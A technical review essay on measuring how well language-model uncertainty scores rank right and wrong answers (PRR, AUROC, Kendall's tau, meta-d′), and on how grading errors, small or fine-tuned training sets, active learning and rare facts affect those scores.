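*Why Don't You Know?* scored its uncertainty methods by their prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. As *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) explains, the calculation starts with a curve showing the average quality of the remaining answers as a growing share of the most uncertain ones is removed. PRR compares the area under this curve with the areas for random removal and for a perfect ranking. A negative PRR means that removing answers by their uncertainty score does worse than removing them at random.

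For the five answers used earlier to illustrate the AUROC, the right ones had confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.6 and 0.3. The accuracy of the remaining answers is:

| Answers kept | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by confidence | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Ranked perfectly | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Removed at random | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

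Using the averages in place of the areas, the PRR is (0.803 − 0.600) / (0.870 − 0.600), or 0.75.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) prefers the PRR because its scaling makes it robust when right and wrong answers are unbalanced. The PRR also works with partial credit, whereas the AUROC requires each answer to be marked right or wrong. But studies cut off the PRR's curve at different points. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) stops after discarding 50% of cases and *Why Don't You Know?* after 75%, so their values are not comparable.

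The PRR and the AUROC can also rank scores differently, because the PRR gives extra weight to the most confident answers. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of one model on 30 competition problems. The original version had the higher AUROC (0.729 against 0.694), while a version trained to imitate a larger model had the higher PRR (0.375 against 0.221). With so few problems, neither difference is strong evidence that one version's score is better.

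On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, the version trained by reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.255 and a PRR of −0.854. An AUROC this far below chance means the score is informative but its sign is reversed, so inverting the score would give an AUROC of 0.745.

Kendall's tau is a rank correlation that compares every pair of answers. It takes the number of pairs in which the more confident answer is better, subtracts the number in which it is worse, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Tau runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. It suits outcomes with many levels, such as a translation's quality or the loss on each example. With right-or-wrong grades, many pairs tie, so even a perfect ranking of the five answers above would give a tau of only 0.6. Their actual tau is (5 − 1) / 10, or 0.4. Some versions of tau correct for ties, so a study should state which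 one it used.

Some papers report an AUROC for a different task. Xia and colleagues note that researchers also use ranking measures to test whether confidence separates familiar inputs from out-of-distribution ones. The "positive" cases are then the unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the model answered them correctly. If a model's entropy is 0.2 on every familiar question and 1.3 on every unfamiliar one, its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar questions is a perfect 1. But its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones among the unfamiliar questions is 0.5, because those questions all have the same score.

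### Why AUROC tends to fall with accuracy

If every answer is a guess with the same chance of being right, no score can rank the answers by how likely they are to be correct. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) makes this point about people in psychology experiments. When someone performs at chance, their correct responses are lucky guesses, and nothing distinguishes them from the errors.

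The same limit applies in part when a model guesses only some of the time. Suppose it answers four-option questions, knows some of the answers and picks at random on the rest. Suppose also that its score perfectly separates the questions it knows from those it guesses. The AUROC still depends on how much it knows:

| Share of answers known | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.90 |
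| 20% | 40% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 32.5% | 0.65 |
| 0% | 25% | 0.50 |

The score is as good as it can be in every row. The AUROC falls because lucky guesses make up a growing share of the right answers, and the score can't distinguish them from wrong guesses. A lower AUROC on a sparse task may therefore reflect lower accuracy, even if the score identifies guesses as well as before.

This is only a tendency. In open-ended questions, a random guess at a name or date is almost never right, so a model that answers only 5% of the questions correctly, because it knows those answers, could still have an AUROC near 1. Accuracy also did not predict how the four models in Cacioli's study of token log-probabilities ranked on informativeness. On the trivia questions, the least accurate model (47.8%) had the highest AUROC and the most accurate (62.7%) had the lowest. On a second set of questions, accuracy and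 informativeness had a rank correlation of zero.

Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing tasks at equal accuracy, for instance by matching questions for difficulty, or by using a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

### Measures from signal detection theory

Signal detection theory comes from the study of perception. In a typical experiment, a person decides whether a faint tone was present and then rates their confidence. The theory assumes that each trial produces an internal signal, which is stronger on average when there is a tone. The person's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average signals with and without a tone, measured in standard deviations.

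An ideal observer's d′ predicts how its confidence will relate to its correctness. We can therefore calculate the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce a person's actual confidence ratings, which is called meta-d′. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′, called the M-ratio, measures the share of the available evidence that the ratings use. A value of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence is lost.

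*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the meta-d′ approach for AI systems wherever possible, but notes that recent work questions whether the M-ratio is fully independent of performance. Fleming and Lau point out that the ratio can also take extreme values when d′ is small. d′ is small when accuracy is close to chance, which is where a study of sparse data would most need to adjust for performance.

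The method also requires a task with a choice between two alternatives. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes its use on open-ended trivia questions. Cacioli used it that way in an earlier version of the study but now argues that it doesn't apply. An open-ended question has no equivalent of the "tone absent" condition, which is needed to compute d′. Treating correctness as the condition makes d′ and meta-d′ depend on the same table of numbers, so their ratio comes out near 1 whatever the model does.

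Cacioli's replacement is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, divided by the entropy of correctness:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing its confidence, so the ratio is the share of that uncertainty that the confidence removes. To compute it, Cacioli sorted the confidence values into eight groups and subtracted the average result for shuffled scores, because small samples inflate estimates of mutual information. The four models scored between 0.151 and 0.300 on the trivia questions. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points for the highest-scoring model and 17.4 for the lowest-scoring one.

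This measure ranked the models in the same order as the AUROC did. It adjusts for the overall share of right answers but not for guessing, so in the four-option example it would still fall from 0.73 to 0 as the share of known answers fell from 80% to 0%.

### Errors in grading

The AUROC depends on the grades as much as on the scores, and a program usually grades open-ended answers. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) distinguish grading errors unrelated to the score, which add noise and can move the AUROC towards 0.5, from errors that share a bias with the score, which can raise or lower it.

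Even random grading errors can substantially lower the measured AUROC when right answers are rare. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 and the grader misjudges 5% of answers at random. If half the answers are right, the measured AUROC is 0.77. If only 5% are right, about half of the answers graded as right are wrong, and the measured AUROC drops to 0.65.

Answer length often biases both the uncertainty score and the grades used to test it. The probability of a whole answer falls with its length, and graders that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer tend to mark long answers down. Santilli and colleagues compared seven graders on four datasets and four models. Under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, using an answer's length as its uncertainty score did about as well as established methods. When another language model did the grading, length ranked last. Language-model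 graders also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers, though Santilli and colleagues advise checking them against human judgments on every new task.

Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper reported that less accurate models always had more informative confidence, but this pattern no longer held after a grading error of this type was corrected. The original grader often missed a correct name inside a longer sentence, and it rejected 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. Fixing this raised Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and lowered its AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792. The new grader is still imperfect, since people judged 18.4% of the answers it rejected to be correct.

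### Which tokens to score

A model may answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, a sentence containing that letter, or a page of reasoning that ends with it. In the two longer forms, averaging uncertainty over all the tokens can hide how uncertain the model is about the letter.

In long reasoning, a token's position also affects how informative its score is. Li and colleagues trained one model in three ways on the same mathematics problems and tracked its confidence through each solution. After reinforcement learning, confidence was uninformative at the start and became reliable once the model had committed to an approach. After training to imitate a larger model, confidence was useful early on, but later it could be higher on wrong solutions than on right ones. Averaging confidence over the full solution can hide both patterns.

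A researcher who tries many token choices and reports the best one will also get an AUROC that is too high. With a small test set, it is safer to make the choice on separate questions or to report the AUROC for every choice.

### Near-zero entropy in very small models

In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) concluded that token entropy is "effectively blind" in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Average entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers in 32 of 35 settings, so the score appears saturated.

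One of the study's examples contradicts that reading. A model with 0.5 billion parameters answered a four-option question with "D", at a reported entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C. Mudgal explains that the model is confident about each token but not about the answer. But a one-letter answer is a single token, so that distinction doesn't apply here. If "D" had a probability above 0.999, as the study reports for such tokens, the chance that at least three of five samples would give another letter would be about one in 100 million.

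The entropy and the samples therefore cannot describe the same distribution. The software may have computed the entropy with different settings or a different prompt, or misread the letters in the sampled answers. Sampling one question many times and comparing the answer frequencies with the recorded probabilities would help find the fault.

The accuracy figures also suggest grading faults. Two of the models scored between 0% and 8% on a test with two options per question, where guessing gives 50%. A third model scored 70% in one setting and 40% in another on the same test. Each setting had only 20 to 50 questions, so chance could explain part of that gap, but not a score of 0%. The 35 settings are also less varied than they sound, because they pair only four small models with different larger ones.

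The near-zero entropy may be genuine for one of the four models, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, since its repeated samples agreed with each other even when they were wrong. Mudgal's proposed remedy, semantic entropy, failed on this model because it measures disagreement in meaning between samples, and there was little to measure. In a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, Cacioli found that the entropy of the first token had an AUROC of 0.701 on 1,000 trivia questions.

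## Models trained or fine-tuned on small datasets

The most direct way to test how sparse data affects an uncertainty score is to train the same model on samples of different sizes from one dataset and evaluate the score each time. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) did this in three languages in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, and were surprised to find that some scores became less informative as the training set grew. In a later study of text generation, the number of fine-tuning examples clearly affected only a minority of scores. Evidence from active learning, which uses a model's uncertainty to choose which examples people label next, is weaker than it looks, though researchers who think scores fail when labels are few often cite it.

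### More data and a weaker score in Danish

Ulmer and colleagues used a different task for each language. They drew training sets of three sizes from a larger one, keeping the mix of labels and sentence lengths roughly the same. They tested every model on text both similar to and different from its training data.

| Language | Task | Training sequences | Unfamiliar test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Sorting voice commands by purpose | 10,000, 12,500 or 15,000 | 1,000 commands outside the known categories |
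| Danish | Marking names in news text | 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 | 109 tweets |
| Finnish | Labelling parts of speech | 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 | 2,122 sequences from hospital records, forums, tweets and poetry |

The models were LSTMs, an older type of network trained only on the task data, and BERT models, which were pretrained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned. All of them were classifiers, so they assigned probabilities to a list of labels rather than a whole vocabulary, but the formulas for entropy and the other scores are the same.

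To test the scores, the researchers computed Kendall's tau between each token's uncertainty and its loss. A tau of 1 means that the more uncertain of two tokens always has the higher loss. With the largest Danish training set, the values were:

| Model | Tau on news | Tau on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Single LSTM | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Bayesian LSTM | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Ensemble of ten LSTMs | 0.44 | 0.45 |
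| Variational BERT | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| DDU BERT | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Each figure is the best of several scores for that model. Four of the five were computed from a single label distribution, using measures such as the probability of the top label, although the researchers also tried scores meant to isolate model uncertainty. DDU BERT, a variant designed to detect inputs far from its training data, had the best ranking figure on news, but that figure fell by more than half on tweets, while the figures for the LSTMs hardly changed.

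Ulmer and colleagues compared training-set sizes and found, surprisingly, that DDU BERT's uncertainty on the tweets followed its loss most closely when the model had the least training data. The LSTMs showed the same pattern when the researchers averaged the scores over whole sentences. The paper plots these results as curves over the course of training and tabulates tau only for the largest training sets.

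Ulmer and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning makes a pretrained model forget features that would have raised its uncertainty on unfamiliar text. An LSTM trained from scratch has no such features to lose, which would explain why its score held up better on tweets. They did not test this, and their design complicates it. Every model of a given type trained for the same number of steps, whatever the size of its training set. A BERT model with 1,000 Danish sequences therefore trained on each one about 88 times, and one with 4,000 about 22 times. If the number of updates caused the forgetting, it should have been equally severe at every training-set size.

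The forgetting explanation could still be right if the updates differed in strength. Once a model fits its 1,000 sequences almost perfectly, the loss is close to zero and further steps barely change the weights, so the model may stay closer to its pretrained state. But repeating a small dataset many times also usually saturates the score, and there is no firm theoretical reason to expect one effect to outweigh the other.

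### How far the Danish result goes

The smallest training set in the Danish experiment had 1,000 sequences. Many organisations fine-tune a model on a few dozen examples, and the experiment didn't test sets that small.

The effect also varied by language. In Finnish, DDU BERT's token-level tau improved with more data. In English, most models stayed about the same, while Variational BERT got worse on both the task and the uncertainty measures. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that 5,000 or 10,000 sequences may be enough for models to settle on similar solutions, but they note that they can't separate the effect of set size from that of the task. They also warn that the token-level differences between sizes could come from variation between the five training runs for each model. The tweets are another source of noise because there were only 109.

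More Danish data did make the pretrained models better at giving tweets higher uncertainty than news, regardless of whether they labelled the tweets correctly. With the largest dataset, DDU BERT's AUROC for telling tweets from news was 0.86, while the single LSTM's was 0.50, no better than chance. But the LSTM's uncertainty was better at ranking which tweet labels were likely to be wrong, with a tau of 0.47 against DDU BERT's 0.25. An engineer who wants to detect unusual inputs would prefer DDU BERT with plenty of data, while one who wants to find likely errors on those inputs might prefer the LSTM.

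Tau is also an imperfect test of whether a score finds errors, because it counts pairs of tokens that the model labelled correctly. For a correctly labelled token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the top probability, so the loss and the top-probability score always put two such tokens in the same order. DDU BERT labelled 89% of the tokens in the tweets correctly, so about 79% of pairs consist of two correct tokens. Tau should then be at least 0.58 even if all the remaining pairs are in the wrong order, yet the reported value is 0.25. One possible reason is that the researchers weighted the training loss to make rare labels count more, and may have kept those weights when they computed tau. Either way, a change in tau does not necessarily mean that the score has become better or worse at separating right labels from wrong ones.

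The results for whole sentences are even harder to interpret. In Danish, most models had a negative tau when Ulmer and colleagues averaged uncertainty over a sentence (−0.38 for DDU BERT on tweets), so sentences with higher average uncertainty tended to have lower loss. They call the sentence-level correlation "highest" with the least data, but they may mean only that it was the least negative. Their calibration figures don't help, because every English model has an ECE between 77 and 78, whether its accuracy is 45% or 81%, which suggests an error in the computation.

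The clearest failure in the study had little to do with the amount of data. Two of the LSTM variants, trained on the largest Finnish set, labelled only 27% of words correctly, with an F1 of 0.03 when every label has equal weight. A model that gave every word the most common label would do about as well. Both variants had a tau of 0.00, and one gave almost constant uncertainty in example sentences. An ensemble of ordinary LSTMs trained on the same 10,000 sequences labelled 81% of words correctly and had a tau of 0.29. The two variants' uncertainty was uninformative because they failed to learn the task, and a shortage of examples is only one possible cause of such a failure.

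Ulmer and colleagues also found that uncertainty within a sentence tended to be low on punctuation and high on pieces of split words. Part of a positive tau may therefore come from recognising kinds of token that are generally easy or hard, which even a model with little training could do. The researchers also split the total uncertainty in some Finnish sentences into data uncertainty and model uncertainty. By their estimates, most of it was data uncertainty, and model uncertainty stayed low even on text unlike the training data, where it should in theory be high.

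### Fine-tuning for translation, questions and mathematics

Results from classifiers that choose from a list of labels may not apply to models that write their own answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* tested fine-tuned models on generated text. In its main result, the ranking got worse in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in 104.

The even split comes partly from how the researchers counted. Some of their 12 scores, such as the average log-probability, rise with confidence, and others, such as entropy, rise with uncertainty. According to an appendix, they left each score in its original direction. So for entropy, a fall in the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) is an improvement, but the headline counts appear to treat every fall as a loss.

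In the study's test on common misconceptions, BART's average log-probability and entropy both became more informative between the first pass through the training data and the end of training. The AUROC of average log-probability rose from 0.563 to 0.639, which the researchers marked as an improvement. The AUROC of entropy fell from 0.454 to 0.330, which they marked as a decline, but with the sign of entropy reversed, it rose from 0.546 to 0.670.

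The average token log-probability needs no such correction, because higher values always mean more confidence. The table shows how much its PRR changed by the end of fine-tuning, compared with the untuned model and with the model after one pass through the data. Positive numbers mean the ranking improved.

| Model | Translation, from untuned | Translation, from first pass | Questions, from untuned | Questions, from first pass | Mathematics, from untuned | Mathematics, from first pass |
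|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART Base | 0.209 | 0.131 | 0.626 | 0.010 | −0.467 | 0.016 |
| Flan-T5 Base | 0.335 | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.131 | −0.473 | 0.019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.092 | 0.111 | 0.081 | −0.115 | −0.257 | 0.101 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.117 | 0.147 | 0.574 | 0.157 | −0.292 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.098 | 0.019 | 0.105 | −0.007 | 0.129 | 0.078 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.155 | 0.023 | 0.126 | −0.005 | 0.220 | 0.007 |

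The ranking improved after fine-tuning in 13 of 18 cases. Four of the five declines were in mathematics, and those four have no real baseline. Before fine-tuning, each model's PRR in mathematics differs only in sign from one score to another and doesn't vary between runs. These values look like placeholders, perhaps because the untuned models got almost nothing right, so there was nothing to rank.

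The comparison with the first pass is fairer because by then the model is at least attempting the task. The ranking improved in 15 of 18 cases, including all six in mathematics, though many of the gains were tiny. Across all 12 scores, there were 110 declines since the first pass, but only two were statistically significant. For the average log-probability, the largest decline was Llama's on question answering, where its confidence had often risen without any gain in answer quality. Even that decline was about the size of the variation between runs.

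These results give little sign that fine-tuning generally destroys the ranking from the simplest token-level score, but they do show that the ranking is unstable. A score's PRR could drop by as much as 0.29 from one training pass to the next, and the score with the best ranking early in training was not always the best later.

Some of this instability came from confidence shifting while the answers stayed the same. The researchers looked at pairs of questions where the better answer remained better but went from having the higher confidence after one pass to the lower confidence after the next. For BART and Flan-T5 on question answering and mathematics, at least 80% of these pairs included an answer whose confidence had moved in the wrong direction while its quality had not changed. For Llama on question answering, the share never exceeded about 16%, so the cause differs between models.

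### From 2,000 fine-tuning examples down to 100

The models in that table learned from about 7,000 to 10,000 examples per task, so their training data was not very sparse. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples, with three runs at each size. When every model made the same number of passes through its data, the number of examples had a significant effect on the PRR in 31 of the 216 combinations. When every model instead trained for 2,500 steps, the effect was significant in 13 of them.

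The researchers normally used batches of eight examples, so ten passes take 125 steps with 100 examples and 2,500 steps with 2,000. A model with fewer examples therefore also gets less training when the number of passes is fixed. If both models instead train for 2,500 steps, the one with 100 examples sees each example about 200 times, compared with ten times for the one with 2,000. A smaller dataset always means either fewer updates or more repetition, so no experiment can change only the number of examples. The drop from 31 to 13 suggests that some of the apparent effect of having more data came from training for longer.

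The 13 that remain are probably not flukes, because the researchers corrected for having run 216 tests. But they are only 6% of the combinations, and with three runs per size the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects in the others. The analysis of variance also checks only whether the four sizes differ, so neither count shows that the models with fewer examples had the worse ranking.

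The misconceptions test also involved fine-tuning on little data. The models trained on fewer than 817 questions, because the researchers filtered the full collection of 817 and set some aside for testing. Average log-probability was a weak signal both early in training and at the end, though its AUROC rose in four of the six models. The questions are a more likely cause of the weak signal than the size of the training set, because they were chosen to make popular falsehoods tempting.

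### Letting uncertainty choose the training data

Active learning keeps the number of labels small by using a model's uncertainty scores to choose which examples to label. The model starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool. People label the examples in the pool that it is least certain about, and the model trains again on the enlarged set. This repeats until the labelling budget runs out. If the most uncertain examples are the ones the model gets wrong, it should learn more from their labels than from labels for random examples.

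Methods for choosing which examples to label often fail when labels are few. In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) tested several such methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories. They added 250 labels per round on CIFAR-10, up to 2,000, and 500 per round on CIFAR-100, up to 4,000. No method consistently beat random choice, and some did considerably worse. The best method, which chose photographs on which an ensemble of five networks disagreed, was only marginally better than random choice, and only when the networks learned from the labelled photographs alone.

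Zhao, Jiang and Chen (2024), in *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning*, started with ten labelled images from CIFAR-10 and added ten more in each of 50 rounds. None of the seven established methods they tried for choosing which images to label reliably beat random choice below 100 labels, and almost none did below 500.

The method can fail for more than one reason, so its failure alone is not strong evidence that the score is uninformative. A common explanation for the failure is that a network trained on so few examples can't estimate its own uncertainty, which would make choosing by its scores no better than choosing at random.

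Two of the seven methods Zhao and colleagues tested choose examples for variety and don't use the model's uncertainty about labels. These failed too, which is a reason to doubt that poor uncertainty scores caused the failures. The benefit of choosing carefully can also be small when labels are plentiful. Mittal and colleagues ran a second experiment on CIFAR-10 that began with 5,000 labels and went up to 20,000. Without data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training photographs, the best method beat random choice by 3.2%. With it, all the active learning methods finished within 0.4% of each other. Since the methods differed so little at 20,000 labels, we can't learn much from this test about the quality of an uncertainty score at 200.

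### A control with a fully trained model

*Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) also found that uncertainty methods did no better than random choice with only one to ten photographs per category labelled in each round. It then tested the common explanation by examining whether those methods would have worked with an accurate measure of uncertainty.

The researchers first trained a network on the whole labelled CIFAR-10 dataset. For each photograph, they computed the margin, the difference between the network's two highest probabilities, so a small margin means high uncertainty. They then trained new networks that started with ten labelled photographs and gained ten more in each round, using the first network's margins to choose which to add. They averaged the results over 100 networks.

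Choosing the photographs with the smallest margins led to poor accuracy, worse than the ordinary uncertainty methods achieved, even though the margins were better information about difficulty than those methods' supposedly unreliable scores. So the fact that uncertainty methods fail to beat random choice doesn't prove that their scores are random, because a good score can fail in the same way.

Hacohen and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which some cases are easy to learn and others are hard. In their example, 80% of cases are easy, and the error on them falls as $e^{-m_1}$ with the number of easy training examples $m_1$. The error on the hard cases falls ten times more slowly with the number of hard examples $m_2$. The total error is:

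$$E = 0.8\,e^{-m_1} + 0.2\,e^{-0.1\,m_2}$$

With $m$ randomly chosen examples, 80% of them easy, one more easy example lowers the error at a rate of $0.8\,e^{-0.8m}$ and one more hard example at a rate of $0.02\,e^{-0.02m}$. When $m$ is 1, the rates are 0.36 and 0.02, so the easy example lowers the error about 18 times as much. The rates are equal when $m$ is about 4.7. When $m$ is 10, the rate is 0.0003 for the easy example and 0.016 for the hard one. When there are very few examples, typical cases should therefore be labeled before difficult ones, which is the opposite of what uncertainty-based selection does.

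The number of labels at which the advice reverses will differ for every real task, but experiments supported the prediction. Hacohen and colleagues built a method that groups similar photographs and selects the most typical one in each group for labeling. It did better than every uncertainty method they tried when labels were few, and worse than those methods when labels were plentiful.

The control's margins come from the fully trained network, so they show which photographs remain difficult after a network has seen all the labels, but not which ones a network with ten labelled examples would get wrong. Such a network probably misclassifies most of the pool, so even a perfect detector of its errors would hardly narrow down the choice. The experiment shows that knowing which cases are hard doesn't help early on, but it leaves open how well the small network's own score predicts its errors.

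Hacohen and colleagues still suspect that the small networks' ordinary scores were unreliable. Choosing examples by accurate margins did more harm than choosing by these scores, so they suggest that the scores may have behaved more like random selection. This argument is indirect, and it reverses the usual inference by treating worse-than-random performance as a sign that a score is accurate. Fellaji and Pennerath provide better evidence that scores can be uninformative below about a thousand training images. They compared the uncertainty of right and wrong answers on photographs from the same collection.

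### Active learning and unfamiliar data in text

All the active learning results described so far come from image classifiers, most of them with no pretraining on related data. Pretraining gives language models an advantage. Yuan, Lin and Boyd-Graber (2020), in *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling*, fine-tuned BERT models to classify news articles, film reviews and sentences from medical abstracts, adding 100 labelled sentences in each of ten rounds. On the medical sentences, using the classifier's entropy to choose which sentences to label gave lower accuracy than every other method tested, including random choice.

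Yuan and colleagues argue that a model fine-tuned on so few examples has unreliable confidence, citing earlier work showing that its accuracy can vary widely with the random numbers used to start training. They may well be right, but their argument has the same gap as the one about images, because accurate entropy could also have picked sentences that were too hard to be useful. The medical dataset also has uneven categories, and the 100 most uncertain sentences may resemble each other, in which case labelling all of them adds little.

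Their own method uses the pretrained model's loss instead of the classifier's confidence. Before any fine-tuning, it passes each sentence through the pretrained model and computes the loss on a random 15% of the tokens. It then groups sentences with similar patterns of loss and picks one from the centre of each group. Models trained on these sentences had the highest accuracy overall, especially in the early rounds. Token-level loss from pretraining thus seems to have carried useful information about a task for which the model had no labels. However, the grouping also ensures variety, so the higher accuracy can't be attributed to the loss alone.

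In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual BERT model to tell simple texts from complex ones, using about 6,200 labelled examples in five languages. On held-out texts from the same source, the probability of the top label was among the best uncertainty scores they tried. Discarding the 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty raised the average F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. They conclude that scores of this kind are competitive when resources are plentiful and the texts are familiar, but less reliable when resources are scarce or the subject matter changes.

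Falling accuracy may account for part of that decline. The average F1 was 0.83 on texts from the same source and 0.68 on encyclopedia articles, some of them in languages missing from the fine-tuning data. Suppose accuracy matched these F1 values, and the model guesses between the two labels whenever it doesn't know the answer. A score that perfectly separated known answers from guesses would then have an AUROC of 0.90 on the same-source texts and 0.76 on the articles. An uncertainty score could therefore have a much lower AUROC on the articles even if it detected guesses equally well on both.

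### Examples in the prompt

The smallest training set is a handful of worked examples placed in the prompt. These examples don't change the model's weights, so they can't cause the saturated scores that come from memorising training data over many passes of fine-tuning. The work on multiple-choice questions mentioned earlier found that such examples greatly lowered the ECE of pretrained models but made little difference to models trained to follow instructions. The examples could have lowered the ECE just by showing the model how to phrase its answers, so the drop isn't clear evidence that they taught it when to be uncertain.

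Suppose a model answers two equally common kinds of question, one with 90% accuracy and the other with 60%, and its total probability for each answer, across all wordings, matches these rates. Without examples in the prompt, it splits that probability evenly among three wordings, so the wording it writes has a probability of 0.3 on the first kind and 0.2 on the second, and the ECE is 0.5. A few examples then establish a single wording, which gets the full 0.9 or 0.6, and the ECE falls to zero. The AUROC is 0.70 in both cases because ranking the answers by probability gives the same order.

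A study of how prompt examples affect uncertainty needs to report both the calibration error and how well the uncertainty separates correct answers from incorrect ones, for several numbers of examples. It should also repeat the test with different examples, because when the prompt has only two or three, a single unusual one could shift the model's probabilities on every question.

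## Facts that appear rarely in the training text

If a user asks where an obscure person was born, a model will usually name a city even if that person rarely appears in its training text. The model's token probabilities would be a useful warning if they were lower for made-up answers than for answers learned in training. In theory a calibrated model should show this difference, but the instruction-following models that most people use often give high probabilities to wrong answers about rare facts.

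### How researchers measure rarity

Most AI companies don't publish their training text, so researchers usually estimate a fact's rarity from Wikipedia and from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) measures the popularity of a person or thing by how many languages have a Wikipedia page about it. PopQA, a widely used set of questions built from Wikidata, records the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page.

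A popular subject can still have rare facts. Chicago is famous, but only one article may mention it together with a minor basketball player who was born there. Ni and colleagues therefore also count the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. They tested six models on questions about films and songs, and this joint count predicted accuracy better than the popularity of the subject or the answer alone in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and topic. But at similar joint counts, models did better when the answer was one of the main things written about the subject.

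Counting phrases in the training text itself is more reliable. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) could do this in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* because they trained their own model on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese. A phrase naming one year of an emperor's reign appeared 1,014 times, and a phrase about a general marching out of Longxi appeared 40 times. A phrase they invented for a test, about a campaign against the Arab Empire, never appeared.

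### How a model arrives at a plausible name

Each time a fact appears in training, the model's weights shift slightly towards predicting it. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that a rare fact gets few of these shifts, and that training on more common material can overwrite them. Meanwhile, the model sees many examples of what kind of word comes next, so for a rare fact it can often achieve a lower loss by favouring a generic continuation over the true one. Their example is a model that describes someone born in 18th-century France as a peasant because it has not learned who the person was.

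The same process can produce a famous name in place of an obscure one. When ChatGPT gave the wrong birthplaces for basketball players, the cities it named had articles in a median of 186 Wikipedia language editions, compared with 75 for the correct cities. It also kept reusing the same cities, so only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct.

The evidence for this drift towards famous names is strongest for basketball, where the models knew least, and weaker for other topics. If popularity made no difference, a wrong answer would be more popular than the right one about half the time. For the five other models that Ni and colleagues tested, wrong answers were more popular 69% to 79% of the time for basketball, 48% to 64% for film directors and 44% to 60% for singers. When ChatGPT named the wrong director, that director was typically less popular than the right one.

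### Why a calibrated model must sometimes make things up

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated model will produce false statements at a rate that depends on how many facts appear exactly once in its training text. The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a text mentions one person's birthday five times, another's three times, and two other people's once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so Turing's method estimates a 2 in 10 chance that the next mention will be about someone new.

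If 20% of the birthday statements in real text are about people missing from the training data, a calibrated model gives 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data, the bound is:

$$\text{false statements} \;\geq\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

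Here $n$ is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples, that each contains at most one fact, that all the facts are true, and that the model writes without a prompt. The facts must also be arbitrary, so nobody could work them out from other facts, and every unseen statement must be equally likely to be true. The version above also assumes that no unseen statement is expected to come up more often than another. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this last assumption, the bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough.

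Suppose half the facts appear once in the training text, there are a million documents and a million falsehoods for every fact, and the model is perfectly calibrated. At least 49% of its statements will then be false. But for birthdays, there are only 364 false dates for each true one. The bound's third term, which depends on this ratio, is then 0.82. This pushes the bound below zero, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

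*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to questions and to models that can reply "I don't know". The proof uses the model to classify statements as valid or invalid. For example, suppose 20% of questions are about the birthdays of people missing from the training data. The model assigns equal probability to each of the 365 dates for these people and gives the correct birthday for everyone else.

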